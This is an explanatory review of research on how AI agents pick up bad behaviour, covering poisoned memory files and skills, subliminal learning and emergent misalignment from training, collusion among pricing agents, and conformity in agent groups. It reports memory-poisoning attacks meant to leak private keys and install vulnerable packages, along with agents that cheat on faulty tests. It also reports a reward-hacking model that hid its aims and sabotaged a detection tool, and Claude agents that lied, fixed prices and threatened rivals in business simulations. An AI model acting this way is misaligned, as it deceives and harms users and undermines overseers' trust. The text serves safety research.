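*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in the workspace of an invented software engineer. The researchers first explored whether showing the agents malicious outside content would make them overwrite their own memory files, but this didn't easily work. The main experiments therefore began with the harmful text already in a file, as if the user had copied it from a stranger.

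They planted three rules, each in a different file. The agent was to add code that exposed the user's private key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, and recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for something ordinary, such as a search algorithm or advice on spending. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with three sessions in a row.

| Model | Exposed key | Insecure package | Credit card | Rule still in memory after three sessions, on average |
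|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

The attacks worked in an average of 23% to 63% of trials across the three goals, depending on the model. Each figure for a single goal comes from only ten trials. GPT-5.2's result of zero is also misleading, because the model never identified the package instruction as an attack. It moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, and told the user to install the package.

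Opus 4.7 recognised the credit card rule as a likely attack and ignored it, but usually asked the user whether to delete it instead of deleting it. The rule stayed in the file, where a weaker model could later follow it. Haiku's rate of exposing the key rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the third, apparently because the project by then contained Haiku's own earlier code with the same lines.

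Even an agent that recognises an attack may go along with it. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave coding agents memory files that encouraged them to leave out security checks. Some agents flagged the file as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code.

Attackers have had more success with the memories that chat assistants keep about their users. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. They call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the assistant's style, beliefs or preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of those meant to change how an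 agent uses its tools.

The effort put into the attack may explain the apparent conflict with *Bad Memory*. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents, whereas a simpler attack from earlier research got GPT-5.5 to save the false memory in under 5% of attempts. The targets also differed, and saving a fact about the user is a smaller step than rewriting an instruction file.

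A saved memory can affect a later conversation only if it is loaded again. The researchers put false memories among ordinary ones and started new conversations, where a second model chose which memories to load. In agent tasks related to the false memory, the second model picked it 94% to 98% of the time. Once it was in the context, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In unrelated tasks, the second model picked it 13% to 18% of the time, and agents acted on it in 6% to 17% of cases when it was in the context. The researchers multiplied the success rates of all the steps and got an overall attack success rate of 3% to 66% in related agent tasks.

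A longer delay also offers little protection. *MemHarmBench* (2026) planted memories in agents and triggered them later. As the gap grew from zero to four steps, the number of cases in which the model adopted the memory fell only from 42 to 36 for one model and from 30 to 24 for another.

### Harmless requests that become general rules

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures with no attacker and no misaligned agent. In the experiments, a user asked an agent to do a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note about what it had learned.

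The same model then loaded the note in a new session and received a high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where checking first would have revealed a problem. Without notes, agents acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

The researchers describe the error in terms of scope. Let H be the original conversation and m the note. Then sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson is appropriate, and sc(m) is the set that the note's wording covers. The note is too broad if

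sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation where the lesson doesn't apply. Suppose that acting without asking is right only in situation c₀, and harmful in any other situation x. If the note leaves out c₀, an agent that follows it exactly will go wrong with probability P(x ≠ c₀). Another model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

Better notes wouldn't remove the problem entirely. When the researchers loaded the full transcript of the original conversation instead of notes, the agents still applied the lesson too widely and acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. Using notes usually made this worse.

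Notes from honest work can also lead agents to cheat. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents repair out-of-date tests for correct code, and many agents wrote in their notes that when a test disagrees with the code, they should update the test. The researchers then gave them tasks from ImpossibleBench, the collection of problems with faulty tests that Vaid also used. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of tasks without notes and 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed. In Vaid's experiment, ordinary working notes had passed on almost none of the tendency to cheat. The results may differ because Liang and colleagues' agents had done the same kind of repair up to ten times and recorded it as a procedure.

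A model's attempt to help users can have side effects. After users described being hurt by feedback that hadn't pointed out their mistakes, Opus 4.7 wrote notes about being rigorous. With those notes loaded, it claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

### Learning from experience

Some agents build up a store of strategies from their own past tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects safety. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of software repairs and summarised what had worked. Although these strategies came from ordinary programming, having them in the context reduced the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%.

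Stored experiences can also teach an agent to seek good ratings. In 40 test cases, the researchers wrote past experiences in which a certain response had been well received, then gave the agent a situation where that response was wrong. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the response in more than 60% of cases. For example, one medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. No model behaved unsafely without the stored experiences.

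In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built up its own memories over 100 exchanges. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. The change was sudden, but the researchers tested the agent with only ten questions at a time, so the exact course of the change is uncertain.

Agents can store programs as well as advice. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task for which they might write a small tool, such as one that unpacks archives, and then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the stored tool was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check. The study had no comparison group of agents that did the second task afresh, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe behaviour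 came from reusing tools.

Developers often call such stored tools and procedures skills, and many agents can draw on the same library of them. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks hidden in an agent's current session, its memory and its reusable skills, and found that skills were the most vulnerable. Agents are also poor at screening tools for malicious code. When Shao and colleagues hid such code in popular public projects and offered the projects to six models as tools, no model rejected more than 7.28% of them. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk about malicious skills on ClawHub, a public skill library. These skills altered agents' memory files so that the attack would persist.

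### Memories shared between users

A company may run one agent with a single memory shared by many employees. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores that definition. When another user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

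In tests with two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, one user's harmless convention changed a later user's result in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose conventions likely to cause trouble and tested only GPT-4o, an older model, so everyday rates could be much lower. But each affected user received a plausible answer and had no reason to suspect that it relied on someone else's convention.

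Labelling memories with their owners doesn't always help. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the shared memory recorded who held each preference, and agents had instructions not to apply other people's preferences, but some still did. In one case, a user who liked extra ice ordered a milk tea, and the agent followed another customer's order for the same drink served hot.

A shared memory store also lets one bad entry reach many agents without any of them passing it on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that bad content can spread this way faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store.

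Not every bias spreads through a shared store, however. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) filled one with answers that a biased judge had picked for being long. Agents that later read them shifted towards long answers when running on DeepSeek V4-Chat, but not on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro or on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards citing authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The comparison between models used only six test tasks, and Liu ran it only once on Sonnet, so larger biases or other kinds of task might still affect those two models.

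## Can contact with other AI systems change the model itself?

Training changes a model's weights, whereas reading a bad note in a shared memory store does not. Models now have a good deal of contact with one another during training. A model may learn from text another model wrote, scores another model gave, or the results of working with and competing against other agents. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material.

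Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. It is an inexpensive way to give a small model some of a large one's abilities. Developers can filter the teacher's text before the student trains on it, but removing undesirable content may not prevent the student from learning undesirable behaviour.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can fail. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, which removed 23% to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Then they trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. After this training,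 the model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to open questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

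The transfer needed training. When the researchers put the same kind of number lists in a model's prompt as examples, the model did not pick up the trait. (The bias in *Thought Virus* did travel through prompts, but there the first agent openly promoted a chosen number.)

Transfer also depended on the two models' starting weights. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of that model but had no reliable effect on different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could influence each other and reportedly started from the same weights.

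### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this dependence. Suppose that the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and that a small amount of training then moves the teacher to θ₀ + d. The change d is what made the teacher love owls. The student now takes one small training step to bring its output on some input x, such as a list of numbers, closer to the teacher's. If the student minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, its own weights change by approximately

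Δ ≈ η JᵀJ d

Here η is the size of the step, and J is a table that records how much each output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes together:

d · Δ ≈ η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless d has no effect on the output for x. The argument holds even if x is unrelated to owls.

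The intuition is that training the teacher to prefer owls also slightly changed everything else it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to reproduce those differences by repeating part of the teacher's weight change, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a student with different starting weights, learning the same number patterns may change the weights quite differently.

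The theorem covers one small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, but the teacher in the owl experiment only had an instruction in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps to explain the prompted case. An instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When the researchers added this vector to a teacher, students trained on its output named cats about 20 times as often as the untrained model. When they removed the vector's direction from the model that generated the data, the transfer stopped.

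### How dependable is the effect?

The 2026 replications agree that subliminal learning occurs but disagree about how much it takes to prevent it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to a popular shortcut in training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is a frozen table of weights, and B and A are two thin tables that training adjusts. The rank r is their width, which limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, and α controls the size of that change. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, preferences for animals transferred best at intermediate ranks, with the preference for cats transferring best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, and they never found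 it in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the student's instructions. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's default opening line ("You are Qwen…") in its prompt. When tested with the same line, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies, compared with 12.9% without the line, which was close to the 8.9% baseline. In similar tests with cats and eagles, switching off the trained addition at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A student can therefore have a trait that a test with slightly different instructions would miss, or that would rarely appear in ordinary use.

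In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a different answer about LoRA. They found transfer in Pythia-160M, a very small open model, even when they trained all the weights. They also tested how similar the teacher and student have to be for transfer to occur. In the table, a student counts as a success only if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

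| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successful students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
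| Pythia and OLMo, another model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. The gains in the last column exclude the students that failed, so the average student of an unrelated teacher gained even less.

Some of the hidden signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies in a biased teacher's output, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models, using related methods, found that this kind of scrambling removed nearly all of the transfer. The signal therefore probably takes more than one form.

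A model can also pick up a preference from another model without reading its text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge with a hidden preference scored a student model's attempts at each task, and the student acquired the preference through the scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge ran on a different model, or when they had given it the same preference using different data. The result is relevant to developers who let one copy of a model grade another, since the effect appeared in that arrangement.

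*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tests systems most like the agents in earlier experiments. The researchers gave a teacher agent an unsafe preference, then trained a student only on records of safe tasks from which they had removed telltale keywords. The student still picked up the preference. In one version, the preference was to use chmod, a command that changes who can access a file, before trying other commands. In two of the settings, the agent only chose a plan and did not carry it out, so those results show a change in preference more than a change in conduct.

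Even the animal experiments leave some doubt about what passes to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student which starts naming owls may have acquired the teacher's liking for owls, or may only have become more likely to mention them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often move towards both the teacher's trait and similar ones, which a developer who tests only for the original trait could miss. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that a trait passed to one student fades only slowly as each student teaches the next.

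Subliminal learning does occur, but not reliably. Most of the detailed studies use small open models and harmless preferences, and changing the training method or prompt can make the effect disappear. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same model, which is common because a developer's own earlier models are a convenient source of training data.

### From insecure code to general malice

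A bad habit that is visible in the training data can have wider effects on a model than one that is hidden. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them. In some, the trained model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

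The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model stayed well behaved even though the assistant's code was the same, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. A malicious assistant is more likely to write code that secretly endangers the user, so training on such code may strengthen that whole character. This is an interpretation, but it explains why the harmless reason made such a difference.

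Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples they used in training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same could happen when a model learns to cheat during a developer's ordinary training. They gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to fool programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production runs, choosing tasks where those tricks worked. The tricks included the configuration file and the early shutdown that Hu and colleagues' small models also learned.

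The model's scores on tests of other bad behaviour rose at the point in training when it learned to cheat. About half of its answers to questions about its goals included reasoning about hiding its real aims. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to reason this way or to sabotage the tool. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of its misalignment in agent tasks remained.

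The meaning of the act mattered here too, because cheating led to much more misbehaviour of other kinds when the model had reason to think it was breaking a rule. In one version, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Cheating alone therefore can't have caused most of that spread.

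### Why a copied cheat might matter more in training

In Vaid's experiments, cheating hardly persisted beyond the session, so the damage from a copied cheat would mostly be limited to one faulty piece of code. Training a new model on the cheat could make the same cheat more likely in all of that model's sessions. If emergent misalignment also occurred, the new model might lie or sabotage in situations unrelated to tests.

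Like the leap-year shortcut, copied cheats can easily get into training data because they pass the tests. The cheats in Vaid's teams also broke an explicit rule, so they resemble the harmful version of MacDiarmid and colleagues' training more than the version that permitted cheating. But many agents in those teams had seen similar cheats labelled as accepted. If that label works like permission in training, it might limit the wider damage while encouraging the cheating itself.

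A few copied cheats may not change a model's general behaviour much. All 6,000 examples in the insecure-code experiment were insecure, and MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately used tasks that their model could cheat on. A developer's usual training data would contain far more honest work. Neither experiment shows how many cheats, mixed with honest transcripts, it would take to change how a model behaves in general.

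### Learning from a partner that is also learning

A model can also learn bad behaviour because that behaviour is rewarded with the partners it meets, even if it never reads or copies a bad example. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns $6 if both choose high and $3 if both choose low. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns $8 and the other earns $1. The table shows what a seller earns over ten days against three partners.

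| Partner's behaviour | Always charge low | Always charge high |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges low | $30 | $10 |
| Always charges high | $80 | $60 |
| Starts high, then copies the seller's previous price | $35 | $60 |

A seller earns more by undercutting a competitor every day if that competitor always charges a high price. If the competitor retaliates against price cuts, the seller earns more by keeping its price high, and customers pay more. A training algorithm that rewards profit would reinforce exploitation in the first case and collusion in the second, even though the rules and the reward are the same.

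The first seller's expected profit is J₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sellers' weights. Training adjusts θ₁ to raise J₁, but the best adjustment depends on θ₂. If the second seller is training too, θ₂ keeps changing, so a pricing strategy that was profitable last week may lose money this week. For example, if the second seller keeps getting undercut, it earns more once it learns to retaliate, and that retaliation makes high prices more profitable than undercutting for the first seller.

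Economists showed where this can lead before language models were in use as agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program kept a table Q of estimated long-run profits and updated it after every round:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ π + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

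Here s is the pair of prices from the previous round, a is the new price and π is the profit it brought. The last term is the best estimated profit from the resulting situation s′, discounted by δ because it lies in the future. α sets how fast the program learns. The programs could not exchange messages, and the formula has no term for agreements or punishment.

After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two such programs typically charged prices that earned them 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts without ever agreeing to keep prices high. However, they were far simpler than language models and needed a very long time in a stable market to learn this behaviour.

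Today's language models can collude without any such training. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight Claude agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The weights did not change during the game, so this was not the kind of learning that Calvano and colleagues studied. The agents presumably drew on what they already knew about price wars. But if a developer used the profits from games like this one as a training signal, the training would reward collusion.

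### What Anthropic's training did to Claude in business

One similar case has been reported at a leading developer. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and avoid fraud, and its score is its final bank balance. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete for the same customers. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents, and this stopped when Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8.

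Anthropic confirms part of this in the system card, which says that Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left this training out for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench. The passage does not mention cartels or the Arena. Anthropic also attributes the dishonesty to both kinds of training together, so the passage does not show which of them caused it.

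Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices with competitors, less often than its predecessors did. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it usually seemed worried about penalties, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had more often given ethical reasons.

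The model did worse on Vending-Bench 2 without the training. The table gives the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's weaker business results to its being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At maximum effort, where its result was especially poor, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at high effort, so the program had to summarise its context more than twice as often. Andon Labs suggests that this contributed to the poor result, because the model may have lost track of its own business.

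Misconduct returned with the next public model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. After removing the old training, Anthropic had said it was working on a replacement that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. It is unclear whether Fable 5 received such training and whether that explains the misconduct.

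Anthropic's statement is good evidence that the training contributed to the dishonesty, since the company knows what it changed and had little to gain by admitting it. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, and Anthropic provided no comparison of two models that differ only in this training. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had also lied and fixed prices in the tests, which suggests either that they had similar training or that the behaviour has other sources as well.

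Training models to cooperate can have side effects. OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent helped make its agents defer to one another.

### From a live interaction to a changed model

A bad habit can pass from one deployed AI system into another's weights only if an agent picks it up during real work, a record of that work enters training, and the trained model shows the habit in a new session where nobody prompts it. Researchers have evidence for each step, but from different experiments. Agents in Vaid's live teams picked up cheats from teammates, though in a test environment. Cursor trained Composer on live use, and the model's weights acquired new bad habits, but these came from the way Cursor scored users' responses and not from another agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that training on cheats can produce a generally worse model, but their model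 discovered during training which cheats worked, with help from planted documents.

No published experiment appears to have followed a single habit through all of these steps. Anderson mentions a real case that came close, in which at least some OpenAI models interacted with the group of agents behind the Hugging Face attack while the models were still in training. The effect on their weights is not public. Future models will also almost certainly train on accounts of the attack. Anderson does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could make each generation of agents more inclined to form such groups.

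Existing methods would be enough for a direct test. Hu and colleagues already have chains of agents in which a trick passes from one agent to the next. They could train one fresh copy of the last agent's model on the work from such a chain and another on honest solutions to the same problems, then give both copies new tasks with no examples to read.

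## Can a group of well-behaved agents settle on a bad norm?

The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high had no bad example to copy. Groups of language models can also reach a bad result without a bad member or any training, if each agent tends to go along with the others. Psychologists call this conformity. Once most of a group supports a position, conformity can keep the group there, even if few members would have chosen it had the group started evenly split.

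### Going along with a wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted this test for models that can process images. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models were always right alone, but began to give the wrong answer when told in the prompt that a group had chosen it. They did so more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

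*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on nine sets of questions, mostly about science and logic. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3% of trials. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, did so in 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

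The rate rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the others in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in another group. Even meaningless labels had an effect. Models in "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

A single dissenter who gives the right answer greatly reduces conformity among people, but a dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference among these models. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%. Adding one honest agent to a team may therefore do little to correct it.

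A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when a copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. Of the answers that didn't change, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer once the model saw what the others had chosen. Without the first check, researchers would have attributed many changes to the group's influence that had another cause.

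Following the others sometimes helped. Of the 960 answers that changed in this way, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. In a further test, the researchers controlled how many of four other agents were right. The model's accuracy was 5.6% when none were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Whether a group benefits from following its majority therefore depends on whether the majority starts out right.

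Agents may conform for more than one reason. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes informational conformity, which means treating others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, which in people means going along to fit in. Up to five of the six models tested showed signs of both. Better evidence may correct an agent that conforms for the first reason, but it may not be enough to correct one that conforms for the second.

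### Majority and bias

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when every member of a group responds to the rest. Most simulations used 50 agents running on the same model, each starting with one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions, and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and didn't see its own previous opinion. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as coffee and tea.

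To measure conformity, the researchers varied the split of opinion in the list and recorded how often an agent chose each side. Almost all the results fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½ { tanh[ β(m + h) ] + 1 }

P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses opinion A. The balance of opinion, m, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent, and at β = 0 the agent chooses at random. h is the agent's own bias, which is positive if the agent favours A. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, which keeps P between 0 and 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field.

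Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1 in a group of 50. These invented values illustrate how a group can get stuck.

| Agents supporting B | m | Current share supporting A | Chance that the next agent chooses A | Group tends to move towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 50% | 60% | A |
| 30 | −0.2 | 40% | 40% | Neither |
| 35 | −0.4 | 30% | 23% | B |
| 45 | −0.8 | 10% | 6% | B |
| 48 | −0.92 | 4% | 4% | Neither |

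From an even split, the group moves towards A, because each agent slightly prefers it. But if more than 30 agents start with B, the agents' tendency to follow the majority outweighs that preference. Support for B grows to about 48 agents and stays there. If a few agents switch to A by chance, the majority's influence brings them back. Physicists call such a state metastable, because it can last a very long time even though the group would not have reached it from an even split.

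A stronger bias prevents this. If h is 0.5 and 45 agents support B, the next agent chooses A 23% of the time. Only 10% of the group currently supports A, so support for A grows and the group returns to A, the opinion its members prefer.

The formula also gives the exact limit. The group stops moving when the average choice matches the current balance, so that m = tanh[β(m + h)]. As the bias grows, the stuck position eventually disappears. At that point, the curve on the right-hand side only just touches the straight line on the left, so both have a slope of 1. The curve's slope there is β(1 − m²), which gives m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the first equation gives the largest bias at which a group can stay stuck:

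h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27, so a bias of 0.1 is below it and 0.5 is above it. If β is 1 or less, the majority's pull is too weak to hold a group against any bias.

In the simulations, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 35 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs settled on each option, and when 45 did, nearly all runs settled on biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always settled on renewable energy, however many agents started with fossil fuels. The starting split didn't determine the outcome for Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question either.

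The formula implies that a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the side they didn't favour for more than 60% of opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit on 20 random pairs for each model, running each pair ten times with about 95% of agents starting on the disfavoured side. The limit correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered. Larger models generally followed the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

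De Marzo and colleagues call these agents "individually aligned", but they estimated each model's bias from its replies to lists of other agents' opinions, not by asking it without a list. So the simulations show groups holding the opposite of the opinion they would choose from an even split. The members would probably also reject that opinion when asked alone, but the study didn't test this. The agents also had little information besides the list, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would have weakened the majority's influence.

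### The tipping point

A temporary minority can push a group into the position it would otherwise avoid. To test this, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that always supported the same opinion, whatever the others said. Let z be the number of these stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let M be the balance of opinion across both. The group settles where

M = tanh[ β(M + h) ] + z(s − M)

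Here s is 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. As z grows, the group's old position eventually disappears, which happens at

z_c = β { 1 − tanh²[ β(M_c + h) ] } − 1

where M_c is the balance at that moment. In the invented example, z_c is about 0.28, so 15 stubborn agents would be enough to turn 50 ordinary agents from A to B. When the 15 left, the others would stay with B, because 48 supporters out of 50 is a position that sustains itself.

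In one simulation, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 Gemma agents from supporting gender self-identification to supporting biological sex classification, and the group kept that position after the stubborn agents had gone. In another, 225 stubborn agents opposed renewable energy, but the 50 ordinary agents returned to supporting it as soon as the pressure ended. The researchers report that, for some opinion pairs, a stubborn group of less than 10% was enough to shift the group.

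To check the predicted tipping points, the researchers raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in steps, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back, and recorded when the ordinary agents switched. The switches clustered around the predictions, and their averages followed the theory closely, though the researchers show this only in a graph and give no overall figure for the error. They allowed only 50 updates at each step. If an update means one agent's reply, as it does elsewhere in the study, each agent answered about once before the number of stubborn agents changed again. Some of the delay in switching could therefore be because the group hadn't had time to settle. This limitation doesn't affect the gender simulation, where the new opinion lasted after the stubborn agents had left.

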